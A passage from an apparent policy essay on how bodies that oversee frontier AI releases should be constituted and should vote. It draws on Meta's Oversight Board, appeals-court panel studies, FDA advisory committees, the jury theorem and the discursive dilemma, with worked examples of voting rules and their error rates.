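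Some developers are trying embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with some, and he wants legislation to require them. Embedded evaluators could see problems that a visiting auditor would miss. But the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because of trade secrets. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a developer can remove an evaluator who makes too much trouble.

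### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also create its own overseer and promise to obey it. The largest attempt is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove content from Facebook and Instagram or leave it up. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 to fund the Board and added $150 million in 2022. The Board picks cases from users' appeals and Meta's own referrals. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but need not accept.

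*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, reports that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part". This is the Board's own count, and it gives a small change in wording the same weight as a new policy, but it still suggests that Meta pays attention. In 2021 the Board upheld Trump's suspension from Facebook but said Meta couldn't make it indefinite because no rule allowed that. Meta then set a two-year term and published rules for similar cases.

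Yoshino and Lemos advise AI companies to create boards with irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, members from around the world, and removal only for cause. They also want boards to publish their reasons and clearly separate binding decisions from advice. These features are sensible, and most would have helped in the Fable 5 affair. But both writers belong to the institution they recommend, and independent critics have focused on what the board may decide, which the two writers discuss only briefly.

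The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *What Kind of Oversight Board Have You Given Us?* (2020) that Meta had given its Oversight Board a narrow jurisdiction that excluded many of the company's most important choices. The Board rules on individual posts but not on how Meta's engineers rank them, which determines what billions of people see. The volume of appeals also limits the Board. By the end of 2021 users had submitted more than a million, and the Board had decided 20 cases.

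Meta also decides the largest value questions itself. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first asking the Board. In April the Board complained that Meta had acted "hastily" and recommended that it study the effects on human rights, but the Board couldn't reverse the changes. An AI company could set up a similar board to hear complaints about refused requests and still decide alone whether to release a model.

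### Anthropic's trust and Google's council

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. They don't rule on models. If they thought Anthropic was taking too much risk, they would have to elect directors who agreed with them and wait for those directors to act.

Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative" and note that directors it appointed now hold a majority of the board. They also point out that its governing agreement isn't public, that trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders keep powers to override it. Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. It presents this as insurance against trustees who prove badly mistaken, but a trust that investors can rewrite is weakest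 when a cautious decision would cost them the most money. This weakness matters more as the company grows. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking about a $30 trillion market.

Formal power may also fail when a board uses it. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's controlling non-profit used their authority to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was reinstated within five days. The employees had shares to sell, and the directors had explained very little about their decision. Anthropic's trustees have not publicly faced a similar test.

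Google's external council on AI ethics had no power. Google announced it on March 26, 2019, with eight members who were to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as facial recognition. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned, and Google closed the council on April 4, before it had met.

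Some people concluded from this that Google should never have invited James, while others thought that a council on disputed values needed a conservative and that the employees' objections had proved it. Google had picked the members privately, without a procedure that either side was obliged to respect, so objecting to them was as legitimate as choosing them.

### Which value questions private bodies can settle

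When companies agree to a rule, they can let a private body apply it to them. The Standards Authority could decide how quickly its members must report an incident to one another, or whether a developer has kept a published promise. A company board can decide whether the company followed its own policy. These decisions may involve difficult judgments, but the companies accepted the procedure in advance and bear most of the harm from a bad ruling.

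These bodies can't decide for everyone else how much risk of mass death is acceptable or who should bear it. The hospital in Toronto didn't join the Standards Authority, elect a trustee or agree to Meta's terms. Human rights law, which Yoshino and Lemos suggest as an outside standard, protects both life and free expression, but a board can't use it to determine whether a 1% chance of disaster is too high. Some industry leaders agree that these choices don't belong to them. Hassabis said of one set of voluntary principles that AI raises questions that "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), and Amodei has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

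Defenders of private bodies can reply that the realistic alternative is worse. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a public agency high salaries, industry funding and fast procedures, but he observes that it never has, though it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations. Until Congress acts, a developer's management or a cabinet secretary acting by letter will decide how much risk to take. A body with independent members and published reasons would be more accountable than either.

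This is a strong argument for letting such a body work now and for obeying it when it is stricter than the law, but a weaker one for deferring to it when it says that a model is safe enough. Members who lose money because the Standards Authority is too cautious about a release can change its rules, while people harmed by a release it approved too readily have nobody to vote out and no supervisor to complain to. Congress could supply the missing authority with a fairly short statute that set the tolerable risk and named an agency to hear appeals, leaving the private body to write the tests. Several bills were circulating by early December 2026, but lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final one should contain, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

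## Who sits on the body

A person might deserve a seat on an AI oversight body because she knows the subject, because the body's decisions affect her, because she belongs to a political party that people voted for, or because she is an ordinary resident with good judgment. Appointment rules often combine these grounds. FINRA's board, for example, includes both brokers, whom its rules affect, and people from outside the industry.

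An expert improves the estimate of p, the probability of danger. She can also end a dispute about values that rests on a factual mistake, such as a colleague's faith in a safeguard that doesn't work. But knowing how a jailbreak works doesn't settle how many lives would outweigh a year's delay in medical research, and her colleagues may defer to her on that too. Judges seem to defer to specialists in a similar way. Miller and Curry found in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals* that judges who specialise in an area of law vote more ideologically there than other judges do, and that colleagues who sit with a specialist tend to vote in line with the specialist's ideology.

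People whose interests are affected know what harm an error can do. A hospital's computer manager can describe the week after a ransomware attack, and a developer can describe how a delayed release affects its customers. However, someone has to decide which interests get a seat, and organised groups are much easier to invite than people with no association to nominate them, such as future patients whom a delayed model would have helped.

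Party members connect the body to voters, who can punish a party for the risks it accepts. But they may vote with their party even on questions it has never considered. An ordinary resident has no career at stake in either kind of error, and if an expert can't explain a decision to her, the reasoning may need more work. But she may side with whoever explains things most fluently, and one or two residents can't represent a whole country. Governments that want more residents usually choose them by lottery.

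### Judges who sit with the other party

The best evidence on mixing people with different values comes from the US federal appeals courts. These courts generally assign judges to panels of three at random, so a judge's colleagues don't depend on the case. Researchers label each judge by the party of the president who appointed her, which is a crude measure of her views but easy to check.

Revesz (1997), in *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit*, found that in environmental cases the ideology of a judge's colleagues predicted her vote better than her own did. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, covered many more subjects, with 14,874 votes in 4,958 published decisions. In the kinds of case where the two parties' judges differed, they cast liberal votes this often:

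| Judge's own party | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| Democratic | 45% | 51% | 63% |

A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees voted about as liberally as a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican ones. The mix of judges also affected case outcomes. Over the whole sample, panels of three Democratic appointees reached a liberal result 61% of the time. Replacing one of them with a Republican appointee, whom the other two could outvote, lowered this to 50%. Panels of two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee reached a liberal result 39% of the time, and panels of three Republican appointees did so 34% of the time.

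Some of this is arithmetic, since a panel with more Democratic appointees has more judges who are likely to vote liberal. Sunstein and colleagues calculated that, in the kinds of case where a panel's makeup mattered, the gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels would have been 23 percentage points if judges had ignored one another. The actual gap was 35 points.

The effect did not appear in every area of law. Judges from the two parties voted much alike in criminal appeals, in claims that the government had taken private property, and in challenges to Congress's power over commerce. In abortion and death-penalty cases they disagreed strongly, but the party of their fellow judges made no difference to how they voted. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that judges' convictions on these two subjects are too strong for other judges to shift.

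Nobody has settled why colleagues matter in the other cases. The outnumbered judge may hear a good argument and change her mind. Or she may privately disagree but sign anyway, to avoid the work of writing a dissent and to stay on good terms with people she will sit with for years. The voting records look the same either way. She may also trade her vote for a milder opinion. When all three judges come from one party, discussion may make their views more extreme, as it tends to do among like-minded people, an effect called group polarization.

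In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller emphasised how the threat of dissent can restrain a majority. They studied cases in which Supreme Court doctrine required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the majority's politics favoured rejecting it. Panels drawn from a single party followed the doctrine about a third of the time. Mixed panels followed it 62% of the time, as one would expect if the majority feared that a colleague would expose its failure to follow the doctrine.

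The designers of an AI oversight body should care which explanation is right. If members persuade each other, one cautious member may be worth having even if she always loses the vote. If she influences the others by threatening to dissent, she needs the right to publish her dissent and a court or legislature that might act on it. If she votes with the others to avoid conflict, the body will look more united than it is, and outsiders won't learn that anyone had a 1% threshold.

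Members of an AI oversight body would also have less law to limit their disagreements. A later book, *Studying Judges with Numbers* (Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues, 2006), concluded that the law constrains judges even in hard cases. But members interpreting a phrase such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" wouldn't have decades of precedent to guide them. If they come to feel about AI as judges feel about abortion, mixing members with different views will still change who wins the vote, but it probably won't change anyone's mind.

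### When a party label means something

Congress put party limits like the FTC's on many commissions to build in disagreement, but a president can get around them by choosing people from the other party who agree with him. A 1976 report for the Senate criticized presidents of both parties for having avoided appointing "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other party.

Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested the complaint with records of campaign donations. They identified 722 people whom presidents appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014, and found usable donations for 578 of them. A statistical model placed each of these donors on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative) based on the candidates they gave money to. Feinstein and Hemel compared each president's appointees from his own party with those from the other party.

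The average gap between the two groups was 0.8 under Jimmy Carter, less than one standard deviation among donors. It was about the same under Ronald Reagan, then rose to 1.6 under Bill Clinton and 1.9 under Barack Obama. Since 2000, Democrats appointed by a Republican president have had almost the same views as Democrats appointed by a Democratic president, and the same is true of Republicans.

Feinstein and Hemel think the cause was a change in the parties rather than in the presidents. Carter could find moderate Republicans and Reagan could find conservative Democrats, but by the 1990s there were few of either left. The gap was not widest when the president's opponents controlled the Senate, which is evidence against the other obvious explanation, that senators forced presidents to pick genuine opponents.

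Donations are an imperfect guide to belief, especially for people who may have wanted a job. The study also measures only who sat on the commissions. As Feinstein and Hemel acknowledge, it doesn't show that commissions with more disagreement make better decisions.

A party-balance rule might work about as well for AI as it did under Carter, because views on AI don't divide neatly along party lines. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws that Republicans had written into their own budget bill. A president could find a Democrat who wants lenient rules or a Republican who wants strict ones. Senators who care about balance would learn more by asking each nominee how many times worse she thinks a wrongful release is than a wrongful restriction. She might dodge the question, but any answer would be on the record.

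### Financial ties on drug committees

The FDA has about thirty advisory committees of outside experts who discuss products in public and often vote on whether the agency should approve them. The two committees that review opioid painkillers each have eleven core voting members, one of whom represents consumers (GAO, *FDA Advisory Committees*, 2026). The FDA makes the final decision and can ignore the advice. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that it did so after three of seven meetings in 2025, compared with 16% of the time from 2020 to 2024.

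Many members of FDA advisory committees have worked for the drug industry. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, matched the declared interests of 1,379 members to 15,739 votes between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company whose product was under review had 49% higher odds of voting in its favour than members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, a member with that tie would have about a 60% chance. Members who served on an advisory board for that company and none of its rivals had almost five times the odds of members with no ties, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%.

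Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Their odds were 16% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Genevieve Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that these people may depend less on any single firm, or may have more expertise or scepticism. The study can't separate these explanations because the ties weren't assigned at random. The result also doesn't rule out a real effect, so the contrast with the 49% is weaker than it looks.

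Other research on financial ties and members' votes is less clear. A 2006 study in JAMA found a relationship that one of its authors called "small" in testimony for the consumer group CSPI (2024). *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on members' votes. The evidence on members of the public who speak at meetings was much more consistent. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

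Giving seats to affected people doesn't avoid the problem. The drug committees include patient and consumer representatives, who seldom take money from companies directly but often help to run charities that do. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one such representative was active in a group that drug companies funded that year, and at 11% the money came from the maker of the drug under review. They didn't test whether these ties changed any votes, and a patient may support a new drug because she is ill, not because of the funding. An outsider would still want to know who funds her organisation, but the meeting records often didn't name it.

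In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that he would remove industry representatives from the agency's advisory committees wherever the law allowed. On the opioid committees, these representatives had no vote, and everyone knew they spoke for industry. Removing them did not address other members' less visible ties to industry.

### When most experts have a tie

The Searle Civil Justice Institute points out that the qualifications that make someone useful on a drug committee also tend to create ties to drug companies, so banning anyone with a tie can exclude useful members. The FDA had trouble recruiting members after it tightened its rules on such ties, according to Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts*. For a rare disease, one of the few experts in the world may also be helping to run the trial.

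The same shortage is worse in AI, because many of the few people who can test a frontier model learned how at a developer. The drug studies suggest judging these experts by the kind of ties they have, not the number. An expert who holds shares in the developer whose model is under review, or sits on its advisory board, shouldn't vote on that model. An expert who has done paid testing for several developers is a safer choice.

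The comparison fails when the body sets general rules. A drug company's rivals may gain when its product fails, so a scientist who works for all of them has employers with opposing interests. AI developers' interests are opposed in the same way when the body judges a single release. But when it sets general rules, they may all prefer a high decision threshold, so an expert with contracts from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could be fair between the three and too lenient towards all of them. Pham-Kanter also warned that a biased adviser might take on extra ties to look balanced.

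A body could let experts with ties explain the evidence and answer questions, but not vote. It would keep the benefit of their knowledge, but the studies of public speakers suggest that their testimony will favour their employers, so members should also hear from someone with the opposite bias. If the body needs a particular expert's vote, it can grant an exception and publish the reason. At the 17 most recent opioid meetings that GAO reviewed, the FDA excluded members 15 times, waived a financial conflict once, and seven times let members take part despite appearing partial. But the FDA had still not finalised its guidance on financial conflicts, which Congress had required more than 13 years earlier, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was applying a consistent standard.

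### The EU and UN panels

The European Commission separates experts from interested parties. It has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and an Advisory Forum, both for two-year terms, The Brussels Times reports. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of AI developers. The panel advises on general-purpose models, including their systemic risks, how to evaluate them and which to classify as risky. The forum advises on standards and on putting the law into practice. Its members come from companies, universities and civil society, and bodies such as the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent places.

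This makes it easier to see who is speaking for an interest. It also separates the people who estimate the danger from many of the people who would suffer it. Choosing an evaluation method involves the kind of value judgements that Heather Douglas found in the rat-liver slides, and the panel's scientists will make them without a hospital manager or a consumer advocate present. The Commission receives both sets of advice and decides how to combine them.

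The United Nations chose the 40 members of its AI panel from more than 2,600 candidates in February 2026, after reviews by its telecommunications agency, its digital technology office and UNESCO, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. The UN required a balance of regions and sexes. António Guterres, the secretary-general, wants the panel to let every country take part in AI governance on equal terms, whatever its technical capacity.

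Regional balance brings in members from places that would bear some of the risk but earn little of the revenue. A panel of Californian and British engineers would probably overlook those places. But a computer scientist from Nairobi may have more in common with one from London than with her neighbours. Neither the EU nor the UN selects panel members for their views on acceptable risk, and neither reserves seats for ordinary residents. These gaps matter little while the panels only advise on evidence, but they would matter much more if either panel began to say which models are safe enough.

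### Whether experts share the public's values

The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in the second half of 2024. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it reported that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. About three-quarters of the experts and about a quarter of the public thought AI would benefit them personally.

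These answers don't prove that the two groups have different values. The experts may know more about what AI can do, and they are probably right that they personally will gain from it. Pew also found that 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most experts were hopeful about AI and still wanted it regulated. None of the questions measured how much worse respondents thought one of these errors would be than the other, and opinions may have changed since 2024.

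Older research on other technologies shows that experts and the public can judge risk by different values. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports how different groups ranked thirty activities by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, and experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths in a normal year. Lay people knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they also cared about whether an accident could be catastrophic and whether the people exposed had any choice. Better information about yearly deaths wouldn't have closed that gap. A board of experts who count only expected deaths would leave out things the public has considered and cares about.

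Experts also disagree. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable was 5%, but more than a third of the researchers estimated 10% or higher. An official who may appoint only experts can therefore still choose among very different views and describe the ones she picks as the science.

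### Seven seats under three rules

Suppose a board of seven decides by simple majority whether to restrict models. As in the earlier five-member examples, the member in the median seat, here the fourth most cautious, effectively sets the board's threshold.

This example uses invented thresholds to compare three ways of appointing a seven-member board. The first fills every seat with technical experts. The second gives four seats to the president's party, which is less cautious about AI in this example, and three to the other party. The third appoints two experts who disagree with each other, one hospital manager, one developer, one member from each party, and one ordinary resident.

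| Appointment rule | Members' thresholds | Who holds the median seat | Decision at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 2%, 5%, 10%, **15%**, 20%, 30%, 50% | an expert in the middle of her field | release |
| Party balance | 2%, 3%, 5%, **20%**, 25%, 30%, 50% | the most cautious member of the president's party | release |
| Mixed grounds | 1%, 3%, 5%, **8%**, 20%, 25%, 50% | the resident | restrict |

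The median expert thinks a wrongful release is nearly 6 times as bad as a wrongful restriction. The median party member puts it at 4 times, and the resident at 11.5 times. All three boards have members at both extremes and have read the same evidence, but the mixed board restricts a model that the other two would release.

With party balance, the result depends on the last election. If the other party wins and replaces one of the four with someone at 8%, the median falls from 20% to 8%, even though the other six members stay the same. On the all-expert board, the threshold depends on the field's opinion and on which experts the appointing official picks. The official could move it to 10% by replacing the expert at 20% with one at 8%, and few outsiders would notice.

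On the mixed board, the six members with strong positions cancel each other out, so the decision falls to the resident, the member most likely to be unsure of herself. If she defers to the cautious expert, the median threshold becomes 5% and the board restricts the model. If she defers to the other expert, it becomes 20% and the board releases the model. Either way, the decision would reflect little of her own judgment. She is more likely to use her own judgment if both experts have to explain their disagreement in front of her and she has her own staff to check the experts' claims.

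## How members argue and vote

The seven members in the last example had fixed thresholds and never spoke to one another. Real members discuss a case before they vote, and they need a rule for combining their opinions into one decision. Discussion can make a group better informed, but sometimes it only makes members more confident. The same opinions can produce opposite decisions, depending on what members vote on, in what order, and how many votes a decision needs.

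### Condorcet's argument for groups

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave an argument for deciding in groups that is now called his jury theorem. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as applying to a majority vote between two options, with simple assumptions about members' competence and independence. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

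Suppose five members have to decide whether an attacker can get past a model's safeguards, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- all five are right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%

If five members vote independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With eleven members, that rises to 92%. But if each member has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five will be right 32% of the time, so the group will do worse than any one of its members.

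Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose all five members rely on the same set of tests, and in one case out of five those tests miss the attack that matters, so every member is wrong. In the other cases each member is right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority is now right only 79% of the time, and adding members cannot raise that above 80%. AI oversight bodies are likely to have this problem, because members may all read the same developer's report.

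Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are in tension. When members read the same studies and listen to the same specialists, they become more competent but also more likely to be wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises.

The theorem also needs a right answer for the majority to find, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption. There is a right answer to whether an attacker can break a safeguard and, at least roughly, to whether a model exceeds a risk limit set by Congress. But if members have to choose the limit themselves, and four of the five prefer 20% to 1%, the vote shows what most of them want, not that 20% is correct. That would still be true if a hundred more members agreed. Some philosophers think moral questions have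 correct answers, so the theorem could apply to them in principle. But nobody could check whether members were right more than half the time, and if they were right less than half the time, the majority of a larger group would be even more likely to be wrong.

### What discussion does to a group

In Condorcet's model, members vote without discussing the question. *Are two heads better than one?*, by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and John Morgan, describes two experiments on how well groups make decisions together. In one, students had to notice when the mix of coloured balls in an urn had changed. In the other, they set interest rates in a simulated economy that received a shock at an unknown moment. Students played both games alone and in groups.

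The groups made better decisions than individuals on average, and they were no slower to react. It made no difference whether they decided by majority or had to agree unanimously. Blinder and Morgan also found that a group's results didn't match those of its average, median or best player, so the interaction between members was itself useful.

The Bank of England's *Committees versus individuals* describes a similar game, which students at the London School of Economics played alone and in committees of five. The committees did better, partly because they cancelled out the decisions of whoever was playing badly at the time. The rest of their advantage seemed to come from members learning from how the others responded.

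Both experiments gave players a score, so everyone agreed on what a good result was. A central bank with an inflation target has roughly that kind of agreement, but an AI body without a limit on risk does not. The results are a good reason to estimate p in a group, but they don't show that a group is better than one person at deciding how bad a wrongful release would be.

Groups also waste information. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, found that groups often fail to use facts that only one member knows. They asked students to choose between candidates for a post and varied who received which facts. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a simplified example, which works as well for a model's release. Suppose there are three reasons to release a model and four reasons to restrict it. All three members know every reason for release. They share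 one reason for restriction, and each also knows one that nobody else has heard:

| Member | Reasons to release | Reasons to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | P, Q |
| 2 | A, B, C | P, R |
| 3 | A, B, C | P, S |
| All three together | A, B, C | P, Q, R, S |

Each member sees three reasons for release and two against, and so arrives in favour of it. If members compare only their conclusions, they will find that they all agree. In the original experiment, groups chose the better candidate 83% of the time when every member had all the facts, and much less often when the facts were split among them.

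More discussion doesn't help a group decide unless it brings out facts that only some members know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They gave half of the information to every member and divided the rest among the three. Members spent more of the discussion on what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decision.

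Unshared knowledge is a bigger concern for an oversight body than for most groups, because the body recruits people for knowing different things. A hospital manager may know how long it takes to rebuild a network, and an engineer may know that a classifier is weaker in Portuguese. Each may assume that the point is minor because nobody else has raised it. Before asking for opinions, the chair can ask every member for one relevant fact that the others probably don't know.

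Discussion can also push a group towards an extreme. *What Happened on Deliberation Day* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens met in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussion.

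The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before, even in their private answers, so they weren't just being polite.

Discussion can push a group further in the direction its members already lean, likely for a few reasons. When most members lean one way, most of the arguments they hear do too. People who want the group's approval may shift in the direction it favours. Someone who held an opinion tentatively becomes surer once five others turn out to share it. A board of seven people who all fear AI catastrophe could start with thresholds of around 5% and finish near 1% without learning anything about the model, and a board of seven enthusiasts could move just as far the other way.

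This doesn't prove that the Colorado groups became less reasonable. Perhaps the people in Boulder heard good arguments for a climate treaty that they hadn't thought of. But they heard few arguments against one, which is the better reason to distrust their conclusions. They were also strangers who met once, with no opponents in the room and without the briefing and moderators that organised citizens' panels use. The appeals-court evidence suggests that a body with mixed membership would polarize less.

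As a simple precaution, each member can write down two numbers before the discussion starts: her estimate of p, and how many times worse she thinks a wrongful release would be than a wrongful restriction. The body can then see whether its members disagree about the evidence or about values. If all the members revise their second number in the same direction during the discussion, though nobody has presented anything new, the chair has grounds to invite someone who disagrees.

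### When majorities contradict themselves

Suppose a statute tells a body of three to restrict a model only if it has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are inadequate. The members have finished talking and hold these views:

| | Dangerous capability? | Safeguards inadequate? | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
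| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each member's are consistent. The body finds by two votes to one that the model is dangerous, and by the same margin that the safeguards don't work, but it also votes two to one to release the model.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Philip Pettit showed that it can affect any group that has to give reasons for what it does, and named it the discursive dilemma. He and Christian List later proved that no voting method can always avoid it while satisfying a few conditions that most people would want, such as counting everyone's vote equally and treating every question the same way.

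The body can vote on the conclusion only. It would then release the model, as two of the three members think it should. But it couldn't honestly explain why, since no majority believes that the model is harmless and no majority believes that the safeguards work. A developer with a similar model wouldn't know what to expect.

The body can instead vote on each premise and apply the statute to the results. The model would then be restricted, and the body could publish reasons that support its decision. Pettit preferred this method because he thought a body that owes people reasons should stand by them. However, two of the three members would have to defend an outcome they think is wrong.

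Under a statute like this one, the choice of method also changes how cautious the body is. Whenever a majority says yes to restriction, the same people have said yes to both premises, so voting on premises would restrict the model too. The reverse doesn't hold, as the table shows. If each of the three members independently has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, the methods compare as follows:

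| True state of the model | Voting on premises restricts it | Voting on the conclusion restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, safeguards inadequate | 61% | 49% |
| Dangerous, safeguards adequate | 17% | 11% |

Voting on the premises restricts more of the models the statute is aimed at than voting directly on whether to restrict, but it also restricts more of the other models. If the statute required restriction when either premise was true, voting on the premises would restrict fewer of both.

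Premise voting also invites manipulation. Member 2 thinks that the model has a dangerous capability, but she also thinks that the safeguards are good enough and wants it released. If she can predict the premise votes, she can claim to doubt the capability. The body then finds, by two votes to one, that the model has no dangerous capability, and releases it. Under conclusion voting she has nothing to gain by lying, because a sincere vote for release is already her best move.

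Conclusion voting has its own weakness, because members never have to say what they think of the evidence. Whichever method a body uses, someone decides how to divide the question. A chair who wants the model released could split "safeguards inadequate" into separate votes on the classifier, the identity checks and account monitoring, and require a majority against each one.

I would have the members vote first on the premises listed in the statute and then on the conclusion. If the results conflict, the members would discuss the case again. "Inadequate" is partly a value judgment, so Members 2 and 3 may have seen the same failure rate but disagreed about whether it was tolerable. A second discussion could reveal that. If the votes still conflict, a rule fixed in advance should determine which one counts, so that the chair can't decide the outcome by choosing between them afterwards.

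### Voting in turn or all at once

Until 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees voted aloud in turn and explained their votes as they went, so later voters knew what earlier ones had said. The agency worried that members were copying those who voted before them, and told the committees to vote simultaneously. Urfalino and Costa (2010) point out in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* that the votes stayed public. Members still gave their reasons, but only after the voting had closed.

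Copying earlier voters can be sensible. If you slightly favour approval and four respected colleagues have just voted against it, they may know something that you don't. But if you copy them, your vote adds no information, and the next voter, who sees five votes against, is even more likely to be misled. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change of rule to estimate how often this happened. They concluded that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. But on average only 9% of the votes cast in sequence were herding, because the earlier votes usually agreed with the member or weren't lopsided enough to move her.

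*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, a period in which a new rule stopped members from hearing each other's votes before casting their own. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change, compared with 26% afterwards. Most of the drop seems to have come from changes in the discussion before the vote. Under the new rule, members raised a wider range of topics, asked one another more questions and shared the speaking time more equally. Once the researchers accounted for the range of topics, the voting rule itself had no statistically clear effect on unanimity. They think members had to find out what their colleagues knew before voting because they could no longer wait to hear each other's votes.

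The recommendations apparently improved too. Fewer recommended drugs later left the market or received the FDA's most serious safety warning, even though committees recommended a slightly higher share of drugs than before.

This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and the change in voting order may not explain all of the improvement. In the same year, Congress gave the FDA new powers over drug safety, and the agency was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules. The researchers could also count only the drugs that committees wrongly recommended, not those they wrongly rejected, because nobody can observe the side effects of a drug that never went on sale or count the patients it would have saved.

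Speaking order may matter too. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on the FDA's panel for heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted simultaneously. Simple herding doesn't explain this, because someone who copies earlier votes should end up in the majority. Perhaps the early speakers decided what the discussion was about. This evidence covers only split votes on one panel, but an oversight body could easily draw lots for its speaking order.

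Some people at the FDA, including its commissioner in 2024, have had doubts about advisory committees voting. The campaign group Public Citizen (2024) urged the agency to keep voting questions or even add more. I think Public Citizen was right, because a recorded vote, such as 9 to 4, makes it much harder for officials to pick out only the remarks they liked from the discussion.

### How many votes to require

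A majority of five members, each right 70% of the time, makes both kinds of error equally often. Requiring more votes makes one of them rarer and the other more common. Suppose the members vote on whether a model is dangerous, and vote independently:

| Rule | Releases a dangerous model | Restricts a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to restrict | 83% | 0.2% |
| Four must agree to restrict | 47% | 3% |
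| Three votes decide | 16% | 16% |
| Four must agree to release | 3% | 47% |
| All five must agree to release | 0.2% | 83% |

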